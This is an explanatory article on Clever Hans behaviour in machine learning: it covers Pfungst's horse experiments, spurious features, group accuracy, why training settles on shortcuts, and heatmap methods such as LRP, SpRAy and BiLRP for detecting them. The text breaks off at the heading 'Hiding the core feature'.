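# Clever Hans behaviour in learned models and its removal with disentangled representations

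## The horse, the spurious feature and the factors behind the data

In machine learning, a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gives correct outputs by relying on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, instead of the feature the task is about. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an example from medical imaging. Some models classified chest X-rays for COVID-19 just as well after researchers had covered the lungs, so the information they needed evidently lay elsewhere in the image.

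A model of this kind can pass the usual tests because the test images tend to come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same spurious feature. Problems appear when the model is used on images from a new hospital or scanner. Researchers have worked on both finding and removing this fault. One approach tries to remove it by separating, inside the model, the underlying properties that make up each example.

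### The horse

Clever Hans behaviour is named after a horse in Berlin. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) described the exhibitions given by the horse's owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, give the weekday for a date and pick out the discordant note in a chord. Von Osten had taught him for four years with a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots, and charged no entrance fee. Hans also answered some strangers, even when von Osten was away, which made it hard to believe that this was an ordinary circus trick.

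In September 1904 thirteen men examined the pair, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, one the head, another the eyes, others the hands, and saw no signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out deliberate tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not claimed. The commission had also tried questions whose answers von Osten did not know, but in only five trials. In these the horse mostly repeated a number instead of calculating with it, and some of the errors could be blamed on a muddled instruction.

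In October and November Pfungst, working with Stumpf, ran many more trials in which the questioner did not know the answer, and alternated them with trials in which the questioner did. An experimenter would show Hans a numeral card that nobody else could see, then show the same card again after the questioner had looked at it. In one run with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for a hidden 8, then 8 once von Osten had seen the card. He tapped 8 and then 4 for a 4, and 17 and then 10 for a 10. The alternation mattered because a tired or sulking horse would have failed in both conditions.

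For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. For the reading test, Hans had to indicate which of several placards carried a given word.

| Test | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numeral cards | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
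| Finding a word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Across all the tapping tests, Hans was right at most 10% of the time in the first condition and 90 to 100% of the time in the second.

A separate experiment with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He gave 6% correct answers when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. Retellings often wrongly attach these percentages to the knowledge test. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and the horse began to tap. At the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and the horse stopped. Other questioners, including Pfungst, made the same movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst had learned to make them on purpose, he could produce any of the horse's responses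 without asking a question.

Stumpf's report of 9 December explained how this could have happened without fraud. The horse got bread and carrots when it tapped the correct number. Over years of lessons, it had learned to attend to the posture that went with the correct number, which was enough to get the food.

In the daily exhibitions, the questioner nearly always knew the right answer, so a correct response was equally good evidence that the horse could do arithmetic and that it was reading the questioner's posture. Pfungst kept the card and the question the same and varied only what the questioner knew. The horse's accuracy depended on the cue. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as an intervention and compare the horse with an image classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a copyright tag.

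### Features, factors and representations

The same separation of task and cue is easy to see in a toy dataset used by Delzer and Bender (2026) in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Each small synthetic picture has one red square on a plain background, with a little noise added. The task is to tell dark squares from bright ones, so the square's brightness is the core feature, the one the task is meant to depend on. The background's brightness is a spurious feature if it predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.

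Other writers call a spurious feature a "shortcut", "confounder", "artifact" or "bias". Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, treat several of these terms as names for one phenomenon. The choice of term mostly depends on which research community a paper comes from.

Apart from noise, four properties determine each picture of a square: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. Such properties are called factors of variation. The image file contains 64 × 64 pixels rather than a list of these factors. A neural network turns the pixels, layer by layer, into another list of numbers, called the latent representation, and computes its output from that list. Training determines what these numbers represent, but ordinary training does not require each number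 to correspond to one factor.

A classifier is a discriminative model, which takes an input and predicts a label. A generative model learns what the data as a whole look like and can produce new examples. Most work on Clever Hans behaviour concerns classifiers, but Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, also found it in generative models. They trained models on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit class. Given a digit in an unfamiliar colour, some of the models rebuilt it in the colour it had in training, or kept the unfamiliar colour and drew the wrong digit.

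Their models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which maps an input to a probability distribution over latent variables, and a decoder, which turns values of those variables back into an image. It also has a prior, a fixed distribution over the latent variables, usually a standard Gaussian in which the variables are independent. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises encodings that are far from the prior. Running the decoder on values drawn from the prior produces a new image.

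Informally, in a disentangled representation, each factor of variation has its own part, unaffected by the other factors. For the squares, one part would hold the brightness of the square, another the brightness of the background, and others the position. Brightening the background would change only the background part. A classifier could then use the square's brightness and ignore the background's, and a generative model could combine any digit with any colour, including pairs absent from its training data. In an entangled representation, a single number may rise with the brightness of both the square and the background, so there is no clean way to drop one and keep the other. Even a perfect separation doesn't determine which part a classifier should use.

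### Counting by group

Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures of squares, 500 dark and 500 bright. Of the dark squares, 98% have a bright background and 2% have a dark one. For the bright squares, the proportions are reversed. Examples with the same label and the same spurious feature, here the background, form a group, so there are four groups. Now suppose a rule ignores the square and predicts "dark square" when the background is bright and "bright square" when it is dark.

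| Group | Images | Correct under the background rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square, bright background | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Dark square, dark background | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright square, bright background | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright square, dark background | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The rule gets 980 of 1,000 images right, an overall accuracy of 98%. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, here (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 0%. The measures differ only because overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so errors in the two small groups can lower it by at most two points.

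Overall accuracy can rank rules in the wrong order. A rule that used only the square and misclassified one image in twenty in every group would score 95% on all three measures, but it would rank below the background rule on overall accuracy.

The background rule's overall score also depends on the mix of images in the test set. With equal numbers in the four groups, it falls to 50%. On an inverted test set, where the combinations that were rare in training are common, it falls to 2%. Müller and Berens illustrate the problem with this kind of reversal, using a table of label against confounder in which the correlation is positive in training and negative at test time.

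A trained network can come very close to the background rule. Delzer and Bender used these proportions, with 800 of the 1,000 images for training and 200 held out for validation, which is used to compare models. Their network scored 97.5% overall on the validation images, with 49.7% average group accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. These figures mean it misclassified all four validation images from the small groups and one other image. On a test set with 400 images in each group, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

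The same network had scored 100% in every group on the training images. It had fitted the sixteen exceptions individually, which Delzer and Bender attribute to overfitting, so breaking down the training accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem. The validation set did contain evidence of it, but only in four of 200 images.

Models also rely on spurious features to different degrees. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature in the same 98-to-2 proportions. On test images, the network reached 72.7% average group accuracy and 38.2% in the worst group. That is poor, but well above what a rule based on gender alone would achieve.

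### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Hans was superb at reading human posture, and his record counts as a failure only because people wanted him to do arithmetic. Whether a feature is "spurious" similarly depends on what people want a model to do, and researchers use the word more loosely than the calculation above suggests.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal criterion. Far more often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was not something a human would use (53). A paper could count in more than one category.

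Sometimes all of these objections apply. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to use a metal token which technicians lay on the patient before taking an X-ray. The token's position differed between hospitals, so it was a clue to how common the disease was at each one. The token is irrelevant to pneumonia, no doctor would diagnose from it, the clue is useless at a hospital that places the token differently, and a misdiagnosis could hurt someone.

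In other cases, a correlation is spurious by one criterion but not by another. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night correlate because both depend on the moon, and neither causes the other. The correlation is therefore spurious by the statistical definition, but it is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Flowers in photographs of insects are a less clear case. Some researchers count them as spurious because a flower is not part of an insect, but insects do sit on flowers, and a model that relied on this might stay accurate for a long time.

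Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intends. That seems right about relevance and human-likeness. Whether a correlation holds in a given new setting, however, is an empirical question. But no correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so a person still has to choose which settings matter, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely name them.

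The training data alone cannot determine which rule the developer intended. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls data underspecified when several plausible hypotheses describe them equally well. If the 20 exceptional squares were missing from the 1,000, the background rule and the square rule would agree on every image, and no analysis of those images and labels could reveal the intended one. With the exceptions, the square rule fits better, but someone who expected 2% of the labels to be wrong could reasonably take the exceptions for labelling mistakes.

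More data of the same kind need not help either. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example with graphs made of two pieces, drawn from two environments (separate sources of data, such as two hospitals). The first piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments. The second disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If we know which environment each graph came from, we can see that the first piece is the stable one. But when the two sources are pooled in equal numbers, each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time, so these rates no longer show which piece is stable.

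*ZIN* (2022) proves a limit on creating the missing environments from the dataset itself. Under the proof's assumptions, a learner whose only side information is each example's label or position in the dataset cannot identify all the features whose relation to the label is stable. The side information has to add something new, such as a record of which hospital took each image or a person's statement about which feature should count.

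## Why training settles on the spurious feature

Delzer and Bender's network, trained on the squares, ended up close to the background rule, even though sixteen training pictures contradicted that rule and none contradicted the square rule. This happened because of the path training takes from the starting weights to the finished model.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. An example's loss is large when the model is confidently wrong about it and close to zero when the model is confidently right. Each training step uses the gradient to find the small change to the current weights that would lower the average fastest, then makes that change. This need not move the model towards the best final rule. A group with 5% of the examples also contributes little to the average at first.

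### One step of gradient descent

In a simple example, a linear classifier predicts a label, +1 or −1, from two features. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature equals 5 times the label in 95% of examples and −5 times the label in the other 5%. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the logit, then predicts +1 if the logit is positive. Both weights start at zero, and training uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−label × logit)).

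At zero weights, the model gives each label a probability of one half, so its error on every example is 0.5. Each weight then moves by the learning rate, times 0.5, times the average of label × feature. That average is 1 for the core feature and 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5 for the spurious one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are:

- core: 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05
- spurious: 0.1 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 0.225

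In a majority example, the two features agree, and the logit is 0.05 + 5 × 0.225 = 1.175 towards the right class. In a minority example, they disagree, and the logit is 5 × 0.225 − 0.05 = 1.075 towards the wrong class. After one step, the model is 95% accurate and gets every minority example wrong, although one of its two inputs predicts the class perfectly.

If the spurious feature shrinks from ±5 to ±1 and the correlation stays the same, its weight after one step is 0.045, and the model classifies the minority examples correctly, though by a margin of only 0.005. Size counts twice because a larger feature receives a larger weight and is then multiplied by it. At 95% correlation, any spurious feature more than about 1.05 times the size of the core feature has more influence on the prediction after the first step.

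Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named the two properties involved in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. In the example, the core feature is more predictive (100% against 95%), but the spurious feature is more available.

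### Why later steps may not correct the rule

An example's effect on the weights is proportional to the model's current error on it. After the first step, each minority example therefore has about three times the effect of each majority example. But there are 19 majority examples for every minority one, so the spurious weight keeps growing until it peaks a little above 0.5, and then declines. The core weight rises throughout. This toy model eventually recovers, classifying the minority examples correctly after a little over 200 steps.

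On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent tends in the long run towards the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a case where that classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, and proves that gradient descent still approaches it extremely slowly. The ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving the ratio means squaring the training time. The ratio is also larger when the spurious correlation is stronger. The delay arises because the gradients fade as the losses fall, which makes the later steps too small to undo the first ones quickly.

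*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* calls this failure a statistical skew and isolates it in neural networks. The experiment started with two copies of each image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new information, but networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

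The other mechanism, geometric skew, persists even with unlimited training. Real classes contain easy and hard examples, and the more examples there are, the larger the weights a rule based only on the core feature needs to separate them all. A rule that uses the spurious feature for the majority, and the core feature just enough to separate the few minority examples, can need much smaller weights. The widest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that separate the data, so it uses both features in this way. Let r be the size of the core weights needed to separate the minority alone, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples. If the spurious feature is ±1, its final weight is at least 1 − 2√r. When r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, which is enough for a flipped spurious feature to overturn many predictions.

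A large network can also memorise. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, used nearly the same set-up as the worked example, with a scale factor of 5 and a 90% correlation, but added random inputs unique to each example, like the noise in a photograph. Without this noise, the model first learned the spurious feature, then moved to the core feature to get the minority examples right, and did well on new data. With the noise, the model fitted each minority example using that example's noise. Its training loss still fell to zero, but it failed on new minority examples because their noise was different.

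Once a model has memorised a training example, its error on that example is close to zero, so the example does little to make it learn the core feature. Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with very large training sets. They compared a model that can memorise individual examples with one that cannot. Both reach perfect training accuracy, but on new data the model that can memorise predicts whatever the spurious feature indicates, while the other predicts the correct label. The proof requires enough random input features that the noise in different examples barely overlaps, and a spurious feature large enough for the model to learn it fastest.

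The overfitting in Delzer and Bender's network follows the same pattern. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but barely affect it on majority examples.

An earlier paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), proposed that training favours whichever solution memorises the fewest examples. If the spurious feature is wrong in 2% of cases and a noisy core feature in 10%, the spurious rule leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. This makes sense when the core feature is noisy, but a perfect core feature leaves no exceptions, so the count alone would favour the core rule. To explain failure in that case, we also need the spurious feature's head start.

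### What makes a feature easy to extract

In the worked example, availability depended only on scale, but in a real network it also depends on other factors, including the architecture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location and fell to random guessing when the positions changed. It was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would not have learned the location rule.

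How easy a feature is to learn depends on the learner. The architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method all influence which rule a network learns. Large datasets contain systematic biases too, since cows mostly stand on grass whether there are a thousand photographs or a million.

Saying that a network learns the "easy" feature is circular if "easy" is judged by what the network learned. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by defining a feature's complexity without reference to training, as the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If positive examples have high values and negative ones low values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

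In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the banded ones, even when there were 249 of them. This tendency to learn the simplest predictive feature is called simplicity bias.

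Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less predictive than the others. In another dataset, it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Six networks of different widths and depths scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% once the simple feature was shuffled. The same architectures reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. Simplicity bias therefore lowered their accuracy even on ordinary test data, where Clever Hans behaviour usually does not. They scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, more than the simple feature allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples it misclassifies.

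Shah and colleagues also stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations relied on such artificial data because its features are easy to define. They gave a general definition of simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

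When the core feature is noisy, even an ideal classifier makes some use of a correlated spurious feature, and neither result shows how much use is too much. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for its data. They defined bias as the network's reliance on the spurious feature minus the optimal reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 90% and made the spurious feature less predictive but more available, mostly by amplifying it. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the spurious feature than on the core one. The bias reached 0.53 in one case and grew with the network's depth.

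Linear models, however, showed hardly any bias, while one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks, that availability bias occurs in networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear function, but not in linear ones. The worked example therefore explains only the spurious feature's early lead, which comes from the first gradient step and can fade with training in a linear model.

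In images, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When they made the spurious shape larger, the network relied on it too much, even when it was less predictive than the other shape. They also found that in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

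Predictivity and availability are less separate than they appear in these experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a spurious feature and the label, and found that the feature's measured availability rose with the correlation. The same is true in the worked example, where the first spurious weight is proportional to the feature's size times the strength of its correlation.

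### The timing of the correlation and the noise in training

Work up to 2023 mostly treated the correlation as fixed throughout training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied it over time in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and chose how often the texture matched the object's class during early training. They then trained the networks further on images whose texture strongly predicted the class, and tested them on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object.

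| Texture matched the object in early training | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Making the texture an unreliable predictor of the class early in training clearly helped, but one epoch (one pass through the training data) of biased fine-tuning removed most of the benefit. A spurious feature's early lead therefore doesn't fully explain why training settles on it, because a network that starts with the better rule can still lose that rule. Park and colleagues concluded that the texture must also stay unreliable later in training. Degrading the images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class.

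Noise also affects how much a network relies on a spurious feature, and the effect depends on where the noise enters. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high, using images whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. Colour explained 25.4% of the variance in the raw images, and the digit class explained 16.6%. The networks learned colour first, and the digits became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images increased the networks' reliance on colour. This fits the memorisation account, since noise gives a network something to memorise.

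By contrast, the noise from training on smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. Each training step usually follows a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, and the estimate is less accurate when the batch is smaller. Li and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which examples compete to strengthen either a core subnetwork or a spurious one. The spurious subnetwork wins in full-batch training, but the core one wins when batches are small.

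The theory's all-or-nothing conclusion goes further than the evidence. It assumes that the two subnetworks are separate from the start. The reported accuracies, 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for batches of 128, come from ordinary test data, where colour alone would give about 90%. Both networks had therefore evidently learned a good deal about digits, and the one-point gap is weak evidence of which relied more on colour. Shah and colleagues trained with small batches and searched over batch sizes, and still found extreme simplicity bias. Batch noise probably influences which feature a network relies on, but does not reliably determine it.

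### Do larger or pretrained models rely on spurious features less?

Early theory gave reasons to expect larger networks to do worse, since they can memorise more exceptions, and Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks. However, large models are usually extensively pretrained, which may make core features easier to extract. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* provides limited evidence for this, reporting that a Waterbirds model without pretraining responded less to the core feature.

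Recent comparisons suggest that increasing model size helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models judged answers about images but could rely on cues in the text alone. The larger ones were more accurate overall, but all three did poorly in the hardest test on data from another source. A correction aimed at the spurious cues raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively. The largest model gained the most, which would be unexpected if greater size removed the reliance on those cues.

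*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. Those examples contained accidental patterns, such as short replies in Malay and Indonesian, or a particular format for maths solutions when the question included a character's backstory. The smallest model learned the patterns most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, with no obvious trend across sizes.

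Some evidence seems to favour leaving a pretrained model's representation unchanged. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adapted pretrained language models to predict how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. When only the final layer was trained, removing spurious features changed almost none of the predictions. When all the weights were trained, it changed somewhat more of them, up to 11% in a Qwen model.

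Park and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of frozen image networks, including the large-scale pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. In their test with textured digits, they measured accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with the digit, averaged over ten representations. Accuracy was 58.9% when texture matched the digit at chance level in training, 38.3% at a 75% match, and 0.5% when it always matched. The last result is unsurprising, because no training example separated classifying by digit from classifying by texture. But accuracy also dropped at a 75% match, where many training examples still did.

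The two results may differ because the spurious features in *Belief-Sim* were never very useful, whereas Park and colleagues designed theirs to be useful. Pretraining still made some difference in their experiments. When the texture was unreliable, the classifiers did best on representations that made the digit's shape easy to read.

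## Finding out which feature a model relies on

Measuring accuracy by group reveals Clever Hans behaviour only if someone has already thought of the spurious feature and labelled it. That was easy for the pictures of squares, because Delzer and Bender had put the feature there themselves. With ten thousand photographs from the internet, or a network that another team trained, the first problem is to find a feature the model might be relying on. Heatmaps can reveal cues that nobody expected. Researchers can then test whether the model depends on those cues by hiding or changing part of the input, much as Pfungst tested the horse by fitting it with blinders.

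### Heatmaps and their clusters

A heatmap gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's output on one image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes these scores by working backwards through the network. Suppose the output for "horse" is 6, and two neurons in the layer below contributed to it in the ratio 2 to 1. LRP gives them relevances of 4 and 2. It then splits each of those numbers among the neurons one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The rule for neuron i is

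R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j, and R is relevance. The pixel scores add up to the model's output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on a larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds summary statistics of small image patches to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

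The network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it concentrated at the bottom left of some pictures, on a copyright tag from an online collection of horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it predicted "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. The tag can't account for the Fisher vector classifier's whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had none. Many of those pictures came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied heavily on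 the hurdles.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink it to a small grid, here 20 × 20 cells.
2. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its k most similar ones, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
3. Write the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Put the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of a second matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L = D − W, the graph Laplacian.
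4. Use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the heatmaps (the spectral embedding), and run an ordinary clustering method on these.

The Laplacian is useful because of what it does to a list of numbers v, one per heatmap. The product vᵀLv equals the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all linked pairs. It is zero only when linked heatmaps always have the same number, so every completely separate cluster adds one eigenvalue of zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero. A sudden jump after the first few, called an eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

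For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and the fourth. The heatmaps formed four clusters, which differed in what the classifier relied on: the horse and rider, the hurdles, the tag in portrait pictures, or the tag in landscape pictures. The network's heatmaps formed only one cluster. The photographs also formed one cluster, so clustering the raw images would not have exposed the tag.

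SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out the photographs by repeating their border pixels, which usually produced bands of plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

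Comparing a model's performance with and without a suspected cue can mislead. Both classifiers recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but heatmaps showed that the neural network was using the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. It did better on these pictures because people tend to photograph jumping horses from the front, and the network was good at that view.

Heatmaps show where in an image the evidence is, but not which property of that region the model uses. If a model classifies coloured digits, the relevance falls on the digit whether the model uses colour or shape. SpRAy also compares heatmaps cell by cell, which is presumably why one kind of tag produced two clusters. A cue that changes position between images, or is spread over the whole image, could easily fail to form a cluster. A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether it shows a fault.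 Using the clusters as group labels for repair is more demanding, because each image then has to be in the right cluster.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) tested a framework for finding and reducing such faults on four medical datasets. The framework worked on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, as well as on older architectures.

### Models trained without labels

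A foundation model learns a general-purpose representation from a huge dataset, usually without task labels, and other people then train small classifiers on top of it. Before they do, the model has no "horse" output to explain, but it does provide similarities between images, since it represents some pairs by similar lists of numbers.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used an extension of LRP called BiLRP to explain why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity is the dot product of the two representations, which is a sum with one term for each number in a representation. BiLRP runs LRP on each of these numbers for both images and multiplies the two sets of scores. The result shows which pairs of patches, one from each image, make the images similar.

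The first case was PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to radiology. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its representation to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from a collection on GitHub. Most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some came from GitHub. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy with the two classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy GitHub images as COVID-19. In the pairs of positive X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, BiLRP traced the similarity between the two images to writing on them.

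They also examined general-purpose models, using classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. CLIP relied partly on a logo in the corner of the photograph to match garbage trucks. All the unsupervised models responded to the people in fish photographs and barely to the fish. To measure the effect, they added the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished the classes. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

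| Model beneath the classifier | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

These drops are modest, and even CLIP classified four in five trucks correctly when the picture had a misleading logo on it. The supervised network also lost two points on fish, so training without labels does not explain the whole drop there.

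The last case was factory inspection, where a model learns from pictures of flawless products and flags anything unusual. A simple detector called D2Neighbors scores each picture by its distance from the nearest training pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues split its scores into contributions from coarse and fine image detail, and found that much of the score in the background came from very fine detail unrelated to any defect. They then replaced the software that shrinks the pictures with software that smooths them properly. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the smoothing removed detail that had been raising the anomaly scores. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

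Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and writing in an image helps greatly with this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the frame is often enough to identify the match. This fits the table, where the logo greatly worsens only CLIP's performance.

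A classifier built on a frozen foundation model receives only the model's representation, so it inherits whatever that representation exaggerates or leaves out. If the representation barely encodes the fish in a set of images, a new fish classifier has to rely mostly on the people in them. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP in the same way, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. Fixing a single classifier leaves the fault in the foundation model, where it can affect other classifiers built on it.

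Two repairs to the models support the diagnosis that text and fine detail caused the failures. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought accuracy on the trucks with logos back to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original pictures stayed at 85.2%. Blurring the inputs to D2Neighbors to remove fine detail raised its score under the new resizing from 0.80 to 0.93.

### Hiding the core feature

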